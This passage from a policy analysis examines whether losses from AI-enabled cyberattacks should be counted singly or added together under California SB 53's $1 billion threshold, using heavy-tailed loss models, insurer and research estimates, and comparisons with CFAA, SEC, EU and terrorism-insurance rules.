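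That total doesn't show whether any one loss will pass a damage threshold. The 500 attacks might cost $2 million each, or one might cost almost $1 billion and the rest very little. Under a single-incident test, the largest loss must pass the threshold by itself, whereas aggregation counts the sum of the losses. Estimating the largest loss requires a model of the tail, meaning the rare losses far above the average.

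### Largest loss and total loss in a worked example

Suppose there are 20,000 intrusions a year, each a separate incident that costs at least $100,000. Suppose also that the losses follow a Pareto distribution, a standard formula for heavy-tailed losses:

Chance that a loss exceeds a given sum = ($100,000 ÷ that sum)^α

The tail exponent, α, determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. With an exponent of 2, raising the loss threshold tenfold makes losses above it 100 times as rare, compared with only about 16 times as rare with an exponent of 1.2. A lower exponent therefore means a heavier tail.

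The $1 billion threshold is 10,000 times the minimum loss. With an exponent of 2, each intrusion has a one in 100 million chance of exceeding it, so 20,000 intrusions a year would produce an average of one such loss every 5,000 years. With an exponent of 1.2, the chance is about one in 63,000, and the average rises to roughly one every three years.

When the exponent α is above 1, the average loss is the minimum loss multiplied by α ÷ (α − 1). The average is $200,000 when α is 2 and $600,000 when α is 1.2. The table also includes a third, heavier tail.

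| Tail exponent | Expected yearly total | Typical largest loss in a year (median) | Expected number of losses above $1 billion | Share of the expected total from losses above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $4 billion | $17 million | 0.0002 | 0.01 percent |
| 1.2 | $12 billion | $520 million | 0.32 | 16 percent |
| 1.05 | $42 billion | $1.8 billion | 1.26 | 63 percent |

The yearly total always exceeds $1 billion, because 20,000 losses of at least $100,000 come to at least $2 billion. Whether any single loss exceeds $1 billion depends almost entirely on the exponent. With an exponent of 1.2, the chance of at least one billion-dollar loss in a year is about 27 percent. This is slightly less than the expected number of such losses per year, 0.32, because some years would have more than one.

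The last column shows how much of the damage a single-incident test would capture. With an exponent of 2, the test misses 99.99 percent of the expected total. With an exponent of 1.05, it misses only 37 percent, because a few enormous losses make up most of the damage and each passes the threshold on its own. The share missed shrinks as the tail gets heavier, but the dollar amount missed grows in this example, from about $4 billion to $15.5 billion, because the average loss also rises.

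AI could affect the two tests differently. If models enabled another 20,000 thefts of $100,000 each, the yearly total would rise by $2 billion, but the chance of a single billion-dollar loss would not change. If models doubled the number of intrusions of every size, both the total and the expected number of billion-dollar losses would double. A developer therefore has to judge which kinds of attack its model makes easier, as well as how many more attacks would result.

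### What studies of real losses find about the tail

Published estimates of the exponent for cyber losses tend to be below 1, which means a heavier tail than in any row of the table. A Pareto distribution with such an exponent has no finite average. The average of the recorded losses keeps rising as more are added, because eventually one outweighs most of the earlier ones.

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, estimated an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1 for the number of personal identities lost in each event, which means that an event ten times as large was only about five times as rare. The exponent was the same for different types and sizes of organization, but they estimated that an organization ten times as big could lose up to about 20 times as many identities in one event.

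Converting the number of identities breached into dollars can change whether the average is finite. If a breach 100 times as large cost only ten times as much, a tail exponent of 0.7 for identities would become 1.4 for dollars, and the average loss would be finite. Copied data also probably doesn't count as property damage under SB 53.

Studies of monetary losses also find very heavy tails. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) analyzed losses from cyber events between 2008 and 2020 and found tail exponents below 1 across business sectors and types of risk. A review, *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), gives 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, based on two earlier studies. For comparison, it reports about 0.9 for a French insurer's marine losses and 0.7 to 1.2 for operational losses in different lines of banking.

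The 2021 study used Hill's estimator, which uses only losses above a chosen cutoff. It divides each loss by the cutoff, averages the natural logarithms of the results, and divides 1 by that average. If three losses are 2, 4 and 16 times the cutoff, the estimate is about 0.62. If the largest is 160 times the cutoff instead, the estimate falls to about 0.42. Real studies use far more than three losses, but the largest ones still strongly influence the estimate, and their recorded costs are often uncertain.

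If the exponent were really 0.7, a single-incident test would miss fairly little, because the total of many losses would on average be only about 3.3 times the largest one. But the worked example would then produce about 32 losses a year above $1 billion, far more than seems likely from the known record. Either the example has too many intrusions, or the same exponent doesn't hold all the way from $100,000 to $1 billion.

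A modeler can make the average finite by assuming a maximum loss, but the choice of maximum then largely determines the result. With an exponent of 0.7, the average loss is about $14 million if the maximum is $100 billion and about $29 million if it is $1 trillion. The loss data are of little help in choosing between these maximums.

These estimates may also describe the wrong kind of loss. An organization can lose hundreds of millions of dollars in one attack, but a person can't lose much more than they own or can borrow, so losses from fraud against individuals should have a thinner tail. An exponent estimated from corporate losses would probably be wrong for a model that mainly helps with scams. A single-incident test is also likely to miss nearly all scam losses.

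### How insurers model cyber catastrophes

An insurer can absorb many unrelated claims more easily than one event that hits thousands of its customers at once. Catastrophe models estimate the cost of such events. The modeler lists possible events, such as a cloud outage or a worm (malware that spreads by itself), and gives each a yearly probability. The modeler then works out which insured firms depend on the affected technology and what each would lose.

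The output is a set of exceedance probabilities, each the chance that a loss passes a given sum within a year. Suppose a very small model contains only three independent events:

- a worm that costs $20 billion, with a 1 percent chance each year;
- a cloud outage that costs $3 billion, with a 2 percent chance;
- a poisoned software update that costs $600 million, with a 5 percent chance.

The expected loss is $290 million a year, well below SB 53's $1 billion threshold, but the chance of at least one event above that threshold is about 3 percent. The 3 percent is the more relevant figure because the act refers to the risk of a billion-dollar incident, though the act sets no minimum probability.

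Shared software makes very large losses much more likely. If 10,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year and the attacks are independent, the total loss will be close to $100 million and will rarely exceed $130 million. If the firms all use the same software and an attack hits either all of them or none, the expected total is still $100 million, but they have a 1 percent chance of losing $10 billion and otherwise lose nothing. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that insurers cannot diversify away the risk of an attack on Windows or Amazon's cloud service, because customers in every country and industry rely on them.

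Insurers have little data to estimate such probabilities because many attacks go unreported. Attackers also change their methods, so past claims can be a poor guide to future ones. Schwarcz and Wolff describe how a surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers and led them to double or triple many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to make modeling even harder, because a victim and its insurer may never learn that an attacker used AI.

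Modelers can fill some gaps with expert judgment. ASIS International's *Global Catastrophic Malware Attack Would Be Shocking, Not Impossible, Study Suggests* reports that experts would expect that a major malware attack could reach 5 percent of the world's computers within a week. They would find 10 percent surprising and 25 percent shocking but possible. To estimate a loss from any of these figures, a modeler still has to assume how much damage the malware does to each computer and how long repairs take.

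### A worm scenario with AI

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to a scenario in which worms encrypt, wipe or corrupt data. Halstead and Righetti work at GovAI, a research nonprofit, but their model, like those of insurers, combines the chance of an event with its likely cost.

The first estimate is based on historical losses. It counts two worms that each did at least $1 billion of damage between 2009 and 2025: WannaCry, at about $1 billion, and NotPetya, for which it uses the commonly cited figure of $10 billion. That gives a chance of about 13 percent a year. Because two events are a very small sample, a standard 95 percent range around that rate runs from about 1.5 to 45 percent a year, even if the underlying risk never changed.

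Their model divides the risk into three parts: how many attackers could build such a worm, how willing they would be to release it, and how much damage it would do. The main obstacle is obtaining what they call an "elite exploit", which can take control of widely used software without the victim clicking on anything. The makers of WannaCry and NotPetya used leaked exploits, so they did not have to develop their own.

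The scenario assumes that an open-weight AI model with no safeguards enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. Damage ranges from $1 billion to $150 billion. The upper end reflects worst-case versions of the 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, which, by the scenario's estimate, could have cost about $100 billion. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had tried to limit it to Ukraine.

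In this scenario, the expected damage from the first major worm rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The paper also includes a survey of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The table gives the median answers for 2026.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one worm costing $10 billion or more, with AI | 41 percent | 15 percent |
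| Increase over the chance without further AI progress | 3.5 times | 3 times |
| Expected damage from all such worms, without further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected damage from all such worms, with AI | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The chances in the first row are for a single event, whereas the expected damage is the total from all worms in the year. The survey thus covers both legal questions, but its two answers are hard to reconcile. Halstead and Righetti used the experts' stated chance of a $10 billion worm without further AI progress to calculate expected damage of $2.4 billion a year from the first major worm. When they asked the same group directly about all worms, the answer implied $15 billion a year. Smaller worms are unlikely to explain such a large gap, and Halstead and Righetti consider the $15 billion baseline implausible.

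Only 17 to 21 people answered each wave of the survey, which finished in January 2026. Models have since become much better at developing exploits, particularly with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The median expert had expected AI to give hackers this much help in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. The authors now consider these forecasts too cautious.

A $10 billion worm would easily pass a single-incident test if its damage counts as property damage. It could still fall outside SB 53 if a person used the model only to write the exploit and released the worm themselves. Modelers have no comparable precedent for an attack on the American power grid. According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, a catastrophic attack would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week, some 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

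### SaferAI's model of AI-enabled attacks

A broader attempt came from SaferAI, a research organization. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose a set of representative attack scenarios.
2. Divide each into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per success.
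3. Estimate these factors for a world in which attackers get little or no help from AI.
4. Choose tests of AI ability that could indicate how much a model would help.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if a model could solve tasks of a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation to get a range for expected yearly damage.

In their example of ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, they began with about 700 ransomware crews and individuals. They then kept only groups of about ten people that attack firms of this size, both encrypt and steal data, and get in through software flaws. That left about ten groups, each making about 200 attempts a year.

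An attempt has to succeed at every step. For example, gaining entry works 60 percent of the time and running malicious code works 50 percent of the time. The chance of completing all the steps is 6.4 percent, which gives 128 successful attacks a year. Each costs about $815,000, with $650,000 for recovery plus an average of $165,000 in ransom across victims who pay and those who don't. The worldwide total is about $102 million a year.

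Because the factors multiply, modest improvements in several of them can greatly increase expected damage. If AI raised the success rates of four steps by 10 percentage points each, from 60, 50, 70 and 65 percent, the overall chance of success would rise from 6.4 to about 11.8 percent. Expected damage would rise by 85 percent even if no new attackers appeared.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts whom Murray and colleagues approached gave estimates for the ransomware scenario, discussed their reasons and then revised their answers. They had to judge what success on two sets of hacking tasks would mean for real attacks, and many found this hard to do for extortion. Some argued that AI could find more damaging data to threaten victims with. Others replied that how much a victim pays depends largely on its size and company policy.

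The researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts for all nine scenarios. The simulation produced the following ranges for ransomware attacks on smaller firms.

| AI available to attackers | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Most likely | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best models of October 2025 | $8.8 million a year | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
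| A model that solves every task in both test sets | $30 million a year | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The high estimate in the first row is about 200 times the low one. The $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution, while the $102 million calculated above comes from multiplying best guesses, so their closeness doesn't show that AI made no difference. When the researchers compared averages within the simulations, they found that AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios.

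In the ransomware scenario, human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times larger. The simulated experts predicted that AI would reduce the damage in two scenarios, partly because they gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the tail. The models assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders do not improve their defenses in response. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right.

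The pattern across scenarios is somewhat more useful. Amateur phishing showed the largest increase with the AI of 2025. The estimated numbers of ransomware attackers and successful attacks rose noticeably for small firms but only slightly for large ones. This fits the argument that AI will spread crime across smaller targets, although the estimates come from a language model's judgment rather than observed crime.

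The model is of limited use for a threshold like SB 53's because its high estimate passes $1 billion only by adding together attacks by many unrelated groups around the world, possibly using different companies' models. Reaching $1 billion would take about 1,230 successful attacks at $815,000 each. The percentiles also describe uncertainty about the average yearly damage, so the $1.75 billion figure does not mean a 5 percent chance of losses that high in a given year. The researchers did not model extreme losses separately, and they acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer an estimate of the probability that losses exceed a certain amount.

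### Developers' own harm thresholds

Developers usually rely on capability tests instead of such forecasts. Murray and colleagues describe the typical approach as a series of if-then rules, in which a company applies certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of skill in testing. This avoids many doubtful assumptions, but it does not estimate how likely a billion-dollar loss is or how much the safeguards reduce that chance.

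The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm partly as hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It rated a model's cyber capability "High" if the model removed existing obstacles to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework set no dollar figure for cyber harm, but its catastrophic outcomes included widespread economic damage from automated scams, which would be a dispersed loss.

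Developers' frameworks typically focus on large individual events, even though cybercrime does most of its harm through many smaller ones, according to *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026). Meta's scam outcome is something of an exception. The paper estimates the yearly cost of cybercrime worldwide so that developers can work out how large an increase would cross a given threshold. Its estimate is about $500 billion, with a 90 percent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

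| Additional damage in a year | Increase in cybercrime needed |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.2 percent |
| $10 billion | 2 percent |
| $100 billion, a level at which some companies would consider more safeguards | 20 percent |

The $500 billion consists of about $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and response costs for organizations, and $100 billion in spending on defense. It leaves out business interruption. Both $200 billion figures come from scaling up a survey in one country. For organizations, the researchers multiplied the average cost of a British business's worst incident by three to allow for other incidents, a factor they chose by judgment. Without that adjustment, the figure for organizations would be closer to $65 billion.

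The estimate for individuals is just as sensitive. It starts from a 2020 survey of about 10,000 Americans that asked about six kinds of crime. The calculation assumes these six kinds made up 30 percent of cybercrime against individuals, but the researchers also report that the share had fallen to 14 percent by 2024. Using 14 percent would raise the estimate to about $440 billion.

Even so, $1 billion is a very small part of any plausible total. If the total is $100 billion, the low end of the range, AI would have to increase cybercrime losses by only 1 percent to add that much. If all the extra losses counted together, a developer could expect to cross the threshold with a model that made criminals very slightly more productive. Nobody could check the forecast against total losses afterwards, because Lukosiute and colleagues find the data too poor to detect such increases directly.

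SB 53's threshold is also far below the amounts in some companies' own definitions. A developer that prepared only for harms of $100 billion could correctly conclude that its model was unlikely to cause one, even if the chance of a $2 billion incident was substantial. The model could then pass the company's own test and still pose a catastrophic risk under California law.

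## Rules that add losses together, and whether AI laws should

The losses a model causes can exceed a damage threshold when added up over a year, even if the largest single loss falls below it, so a law has to specify which losses to add together. Lawmakers in other fields have faced the same choice, and their rules differ in what links the losses, the period over which they count, and the total they must reach.

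### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030), has a loss threshold of only $5,000. Reaching it raises the maximum prison sentence for a first offence of intentionally damaging a computer from one year to ten. The law counts the combined losses of one or more people during any one-year period. When the federal government brings the case, the total can also include losses from "a related course of conduct" that affects other computers.

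Suppose a hacker breaks into 50 firms and costs each of them $200. Federal prosecutors can add the losses together to reach $10,000. A firm that sued on its own probably couldn't count the other 49 firms' losses, because private plaintiffs can't use the clause on related conduct.

A private plaintiff can still add up its losses from repeated attacks. Gelman (2004), in *Ninth Circuit holds that Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not require*, describes a dispute between two websites that truckers used to find hauling jobs. One of them, Getloaded, had repeatedly accessed restricted parts of the other's site, and argued that it wasn't liable because no single intrusion had cost $5,000. The federal appeals court for the western states rejected this argument because it would let a skilled attacker carry out thousands of intrusions that each cost $4,999 and never be liable.

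The ruling doesn't settle what SB 53 means, because SB 53's definition doesn't mention losses during a year. The court's reasoning also fits a hacker better than an AI developer. A hacker can deliberately keep each loss just below the threshold, but a developer doesn't decide how criminals divide up their thefts.

The hacking law avoids two difficulties that SB 53 creates. Its definition of loss includes revenue lost when service is interrupted, while SB 53 doesn't say whether that revenue counts. Prosecutors can also rely on damage to ten or more computers in a year instead of the $5,000 loss threshold, so they don't always need a dollar estimate.

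### The SEC's series of related occurrences

Public companies in the United States must tell investors about a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, adopted this rule in July 2023. The rule's definition of an incident includes "a series of related unauthorized occurrences". A company may therefore have to disclose a series of related intrusions even if none is material on its own, as Riely, Pillay and colleagues explain in *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure* (2023).

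The SEC had first proposed a broader rule, under which companies would have had to disclose when a series of individually immaterial incidents became material in the aggregate, according to Cooley's *SEC adopts comprehensive cybersecurity disclosure requirements*. An email fraud in March and an unconnected ransomware attack in August might then have counted together. The SEC dropped this proposal and widened the definition of an incident instead. A summary on JD Supra calls the abandoned standard vague and difficult to apply, which seems fair, since a company would have had to keep a running total of minor incidents with little in common. The word "related" is also imprecise, but it lets a company leave some incidents out.

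The SEC's rule sets neither a time period nor a dollar amount. The SEC declined to name a figure because an incident can be material without crossing a financial threshold. Commissioner Hester Peirce objected that this left the disclosure duty without a clear limit. A fixed sum like California's avoids that objection, but only for someone who can calculate the total loss.

### Europe's rules on recurring incidents

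The European Union has the most explicit linking rules. One, under its network security directive NIS2, covers cloud services, data centres, online marketplaces, search engines, social networks and some other digital providers. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024), an incident is significant, and so reportable, if it causes or could cause the provider a direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5 percent of its yearly turnover, whichever is lower. An incident can also be reportable on other grounds, such as causing a death.

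Smaller incidents count as one significant incident if they meet three conditions:

- they have occurred at least twice within six months;
- they have the same apparent root cause;
- together they pass the financial threshold.

If the same faulty backup system causes three outages in five months, and each costs a large cloud provider €200,000, the provider has to report them as one incident of €600,000. The outages only need to have the same apparent cause, so the provider doesn't have to finish an investigation before adding the losses together.

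Banks, insurers and other financial firms have a similar rule under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) has the same conditions on timing and root cause, and most firms must check for recurring incidents every month. The financial threshold is €100,000, but the incidents must also have affected a critical service and, in most cases, met a second test, such as press coverage or a duration of more than 24 hours.

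Suppose a software bug briefly stops a bank's payment service seven times in five months. Each outage costs €15,000 and gets into the newspapers, so it meets the publicity test but no other. No single outage is a major incident, but together they cost €105,000, which also meets the financial test, so the bank has to report them.

The financial rule also lists what to count. The total includes stolen funds, replacement equipment, overtime, compensation to customers, legal advice and lost revenue, but not security upgrades or insurance premiums. The firm doesn't subtract money it later recovers, and it estimates what it can't measure. A list like this in SB 53 would answer most of the open questions about property damage.

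In both regulations, the stated reason for combining incidents is that repeated failures from one cause can reveal a serious weakness in how a firm manages risk. The aim is to find that weakness, and the combined loss is a sign that it may exist.

### Terrorism insurance and its two thresholds

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created a program under which the federal government pays part of insurers' losses from terrorism. The program combines a minimum loss for each attack with a yearly total. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Title I of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, it works in four steps:

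1. The Treasury secretary certifies an attack as an act of terrorism, which is possible only if insured losses from it exceed $5 million.
2. The government pays nothing unless insured losses from all certified attacks exceed $200 million in a calendar year.
3. Above that, it pays 80 percent of each insurer's losses beyond a deductible, which is 20 percent of the insurer's relevant premiums from the year before.
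4. It pays nothing towards losses above $100 billion in a year.

Fifty attacks that each cost insurers $6 million would total $300 million, enough to start federal payments. A hundred attacks at $4 million each would total more, $400 million, but wouldn't start any payments because the secretary couldn't certify any of the attacks. The per-attack minimum spares everyone from tracking small losses, but it excludes dispersed losses however large their total.

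These figures may change. The Senate passed an extension of the program on September 28, 2026 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The next day, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that both chambers had approved seven-year extensions but still differed on key thresholds.

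| Rule | What links the losses | Period | Sum | Whose losses count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The same offence or, in federal cases, a related course of conduct | Any one year | $5,000 | All the victims' |
| SEC disclosure rule | Related unauthorized occurrences | None | None, but the incident must be material | One company's |
| NIS2 | The same apparent root cause | Six months | More than €500,000 or 5 percent of turnover | One provider's |
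| DORA | The same apparent root cause | Six months | More than €100,000, plus other tests | One financial firm's |
| Terrorism insurance | Certified attacks of more than $5 million each | Calendar year | More than $200 million | All insurers' |

None of these rules requires the maker of a tool to add up the losses that strangers caused other people with it. The SEC and European rules cover a company's own losses, and in a hacking case the prosecutor collects the victims' figures. Terrorism insurance comes closest to a national total, but there insurers have the claims and the Treasury secretary does the counting. Within 15 days of an attack, the secretary must tell Congress whether insured losses will probably exceed $100 billion. California also gives a developer 15 days, but the developer has no claims data to work from.

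### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a template bill for state legislators. The bill would apply a yearly total of losses to AI developers. It would also make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm from their models, so victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless or the model defective.

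The bill's definition of catastrophic harm includes property damage above $1 billion "in the aggregate over any twelve (12) month period". The losses don't have to share an attacker, a plan or any cause other than the AI. The bill also has no equivalent of SB 53's list of model conduct, and one of its stated purposes is to help victims without making them prove the "absence of human control". Thefts directed by people could therefore count if a court accepted that the model had caused them.

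The bill is less clear about which models' damage counts toward the total. It counts deaths and injuries over twelve months from one or more models "developed or controlled by a single frontier AI developer", but the clause on property damage doesn't repeat that phrase. The definition opens by referring to harm from "an AI model", which could mean that property damage is counted one model at a time.

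Suppose company X has two models that do $600 million and $500 million of damage in a year, and company Y has one that does $300 million. The clause has three possible readings.

| What the clause adds together | Totals to compare with $1 billion | Who is strictly liable |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from one model | $600 million, $500 million and $300 million | Nobody |
| Damage from one developer's models | $1.1 billion for X and $300 million for Y | X |
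| Damage from every developer's models | $1.4 billion | X and Y |

The middle reading, which counts all of one company's models together, makes the most sense as policy. Counting each model separately would reward a company for replacing its models often. If it released three in a year and each did $400 million of damage, none would pass the threshold. Counting every company's models together would make one company liable because of what another's models did. But the clause on deaths is limited to a single developer and the clause on property isn't, and a court could reason that the drafters intended the difference. The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), doesn't resolve this, as it states only that the measure is "per event or over any 12-month period". A legislator who used the template could fix the problem by repeating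 the phrase about a single developer in the property clause.

The clause also refers only to "damage to property", whereas SB 53 has "damage to, or loss of, property". A developer could argue that stolen money is lost rather than damaged. That argument may be weak in California, whose civil procedure code treats taking property as a way of injuring it, but the template is meant for any state.

The twelve months can start at any point, which matters when losses build up slowly. If thefts run at $100 million a month from July to the following June, they total $1.2 billion over twelve months but only $600 million in each calendar year. The institute's bill would cover them, but a test based on calendar years, like the one in terrorism insurance, would not.

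A yearly total also makes liability jump at the threshold. If a model causes $990 million of theft in twelve months, its developer owes nothing under the bill, though victims keep their other legal claims. Another $20 million of theft in the same period makes the developer strictly liable for the full $1.01 billion. Victims from the early months might not know for most of a year whether they had a claim under the bill.

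Under the bill, every frontier developer in a model's "chain of development" would share that liability, including one that built an earlier version, and a victim could collect the full amount from any of them. A company that released a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years afterwards.

### Three ways to lose $1.2 billion

Three invented cases show how much the linking condition matters:

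- **The worm.** A model releases a worm that hits 2,000 firms in a day and does $600,000 of damage to each.
- **The extortion campaign.** One group uses a model to extort $300,000 from each of 4,000 firms over eight months.
- **The 400 groups.** In the course of a year, 400 unrelated groups use the same model to take $3 million each, every group from a different firm.

The losses total $1.2 billion in every case, and we assume that the whole sum counts as property damage. We also assume that the model carried out the attacks with no meaningful human oversight and that the victims are ordinary firms, not critical infrastructure.

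The existing rules would do little in these cases. All the losses are far above the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's $5,000 threshold, so they would not need to be added together, but the people the Act would punish are the attackers. Under the SEC and European rules, each victim would consider only its own loss. Terrorism insurance covers attacks meant to coerce the public or the government, so it excludes crime for profit.

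The table therefore uses only each rule's method of linking losses, including the $5 million minimum from terrorism insurance, and applies it to all the victims combined, with a threshold of $1 billion. For the AI bills, the table uses each bill's own dollar threshold.

| Rule or wording | The worm | The extortion campaign | The 400 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, federal case | Passes | Passes | Fails |
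| SEC disclosure rule | Passes | Probably passes | Unclear, probably fails |
| NIS2 and DORA | Passes | Unclear | Unclear, probably fails |
| Terrorism insurance | Passes | Passes only if the campaign is one act | Fails |
| Future of Life Institute bill | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| SB 1047, as passed by the legislature | Passes | Probably passes | Unclear |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Passes | Passes | Probably fails |
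| SB 53, as enacted | Probably passes | Unclear, probably fails | Almost certainly fails |

The worm meets the damage threshold under every wording, unless a court counts each infected firm's losses separately. Whether the other two cases meet it depends on the wording.

Under the European rules, whether the extortion campaign meets the threshold depends partly on how the six-month window works. If the group attacked at an even pace, it hit 500 firms a month, so any six months contain 3,000 attacks causing $900 million in losses. The campaign falls short of the threshold if only losses within six months count, but meets it if two incidents within six months are enough to bring in the rest. The result also depends on whether the group exploited the same weakness everywhere. Combining the losses from the 400 groups would require treating the model itself as the root cause, and at an even pace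 those losses would still reach only $600 million in six months.

SB 1047 is hard to apply to the 400 groups because its clause on autonomous crime referred generally to a model's "conduct", which could mean everything the model did or each group's use of it separately. If the victims had been water utilities, the bill's original wording on "multiple related incidents" would have covered the extortion campaign but probably not the unrelated groups.

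Only the institute's bill clearly covers the 400 groups. It is unclear which developers' models the bill combines, but this doesn't matter here because all the groups used one model.

These results depend heavily on the assumption about oversight. If people had closely directed the attacks, SB 53 as enacted would exclude all three cases, including the worm. SB 1047 would probably have excluded them too, because the victims weren't critical infrastructure. The results for the July 2025 draft and the institute's bill would not change.

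### The case for counting one incident

Supporters of a single-incident test can argue that it limits what a developer has to assess. Under SB 53, a company can ask whether its model could lead to one very large loss, without having to forecast every small fraud its users might commit. The SEC's retreat from its first proposal suggests that regulators see how difficult open-ended aggregation is.

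This advantage is smaller than it looks. SB 53 doesn't define "incident", and insurers and policyholders have fought for years over whether two plane strikes were one event. A plain yearly total avoids that argument because nobody has to decide where one incident ends and the next begins, but it raises a difficult accounting question.

A better argument is that disasters need special rules and ordinary crime doesn't. A firm that loses $300,000 can call the police, claim on its insurance or sue, and when 4,000 such losses are spread over eight months, banks and security firms have time to respond. When 2,000 firms lose their systems on the same day, they compete for the same repair specialists, and their insurers face every claim at once. The Future of Life Institute's own case for strict liability begins with harm from "a single failure" that no victim or insurer could absorb, which describes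 the worm much better than the extortion campaign.

But ordinary law often works badly for small cyber losses as well. The thief may be abroad, and a lawsuit can cost more than the victim lost. A victim couldn't sue a developer under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for building a model carelessly, because the act bars claims for negligent software design. The institute also argues that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. This applies as much to a clinic that lost $300,000 as to a multinational.

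The hardest objection for supporters of aggregation to answer is that any widely used product would pass a yearly total, so the threshold would mostly measure popularity. In 2025, the FBI received reports of about $3 billion in losses from business email compromise. If three companies carried nearly all the email involved, each would have been involved in about $1 billion of fraud on average, yet few people would call email a catastrophic risk. An AI model with 500 million users could reach the same sum if one in every 100,000 of them stole $200,000 with it. An equally dangerous model with a tenth of the users would reach only $100 million.

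SB 53's condition on human oversight weakens this objection. A model that finds a victim, breaks in and demands payment by itself carries out the crime, whereas an email service only delivers a criminal's message. A yearly total that counted only such conduct by models would leave out most misuse of a popular product. The objection applies much more strongly to the institute's bill, which has no such condition.

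How serious the problem is also depends on the consequences of passing the threshold. Under SB 53, a broader definition would mainly give large developers more to assess and report. Under the institute's bill, the developer of a popular model could owe more than $1 billion in damages.

### The case against

The basic complaint about the single-incident test is that it treats equal harms differently. The worm and the extortion campaign use the same model and cost ordinary firms the same amount, but only the worm is likely to count. The campaign might even do more lasting damage, because many small businesses could not survive losing $300,000, whereas Maersk survived losing about $300 million to NotPetya.

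A sudden loss can be more harmful than another loss of the same size, because some attacks also interrupt services that other people need. But SB 53 measures this kind of harm in dollars of property damage, regardless of whether anyone lost a service. A worm that hit 2,000 firms nobody depended on would count as much as one that did the same damage to 2,000 pharmacies.

The test also affects which safeguards a developer prioritizes. Suppose a company can add a safeguard against attacks on large networks or one against automated extortion of small firms, and expects each to prevent $1.2 billion in losses. If only the first reduces the risk of a billion-dollar incident, only the first reduces catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The company may still build the second for other reasons, such as protecting its reputation.

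The most practical problem is that slow losses may never produce a report. The extortion campaign takes $150 million a month. Under the enacted wording, if each extortion is its own incident, the damage never becomes reportable as a catastrophic risk that has materialized, however long the campaign continues. Under a rule that added the losses together, the total would pass $1 billion late in the seventh month, by which time the group would have robbed more than 3,300 of its 4,000 victims. Aggregation at $1 billion would fix the inequality between the cases but do very little to warn anyone in time.

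### Linking by attacker or by cause

A legislature could avoid the extremes by adding losses together only when they are connected. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 did this with the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct", which links losses mainly through the attacker's plan. That wording would cover the extortion campaign and exclude the 400 groups. It also largely answers the objection about popular products, because thefts by thousands of unconnected users would not form one scheme.

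This approach only works if someone can identify the attacker. The Cyber Monitoring Centre could combine the attacks on two British retailers partly because one group was probably behind both. A careful gang might use a new account for each victim. Whether the losses were added together would then depend on how well the gang hid, which has nothing to do with how dangerous the model is.

Adding losses together when they share a root cause, as the European rules do, could work better for a developer. For an AI company, the closest equivalent of a root cause would be a gap in its own safeguards. If all 400 groups used the same trick to get past a model's refusals, the losses they caused would share a cause that the developer can investigate and repair, even though the groups had never heard of one another. That fits the European reason for joining incidents, since repeated losses through one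 gap suggest a weakness in the developer's controls.

The root cause would have to be fairly specific. If "the model was capable enough" could serve as one, every loss would have the same root cause, and the rule would turn back into a yearly total. Europe's word "apparent" would help by letting a developer act on a reasonable suspicion. A legislature could also count losses together if they shared either an attacker or a specific failure of the developer's safeguards.

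### Counting only the added loss

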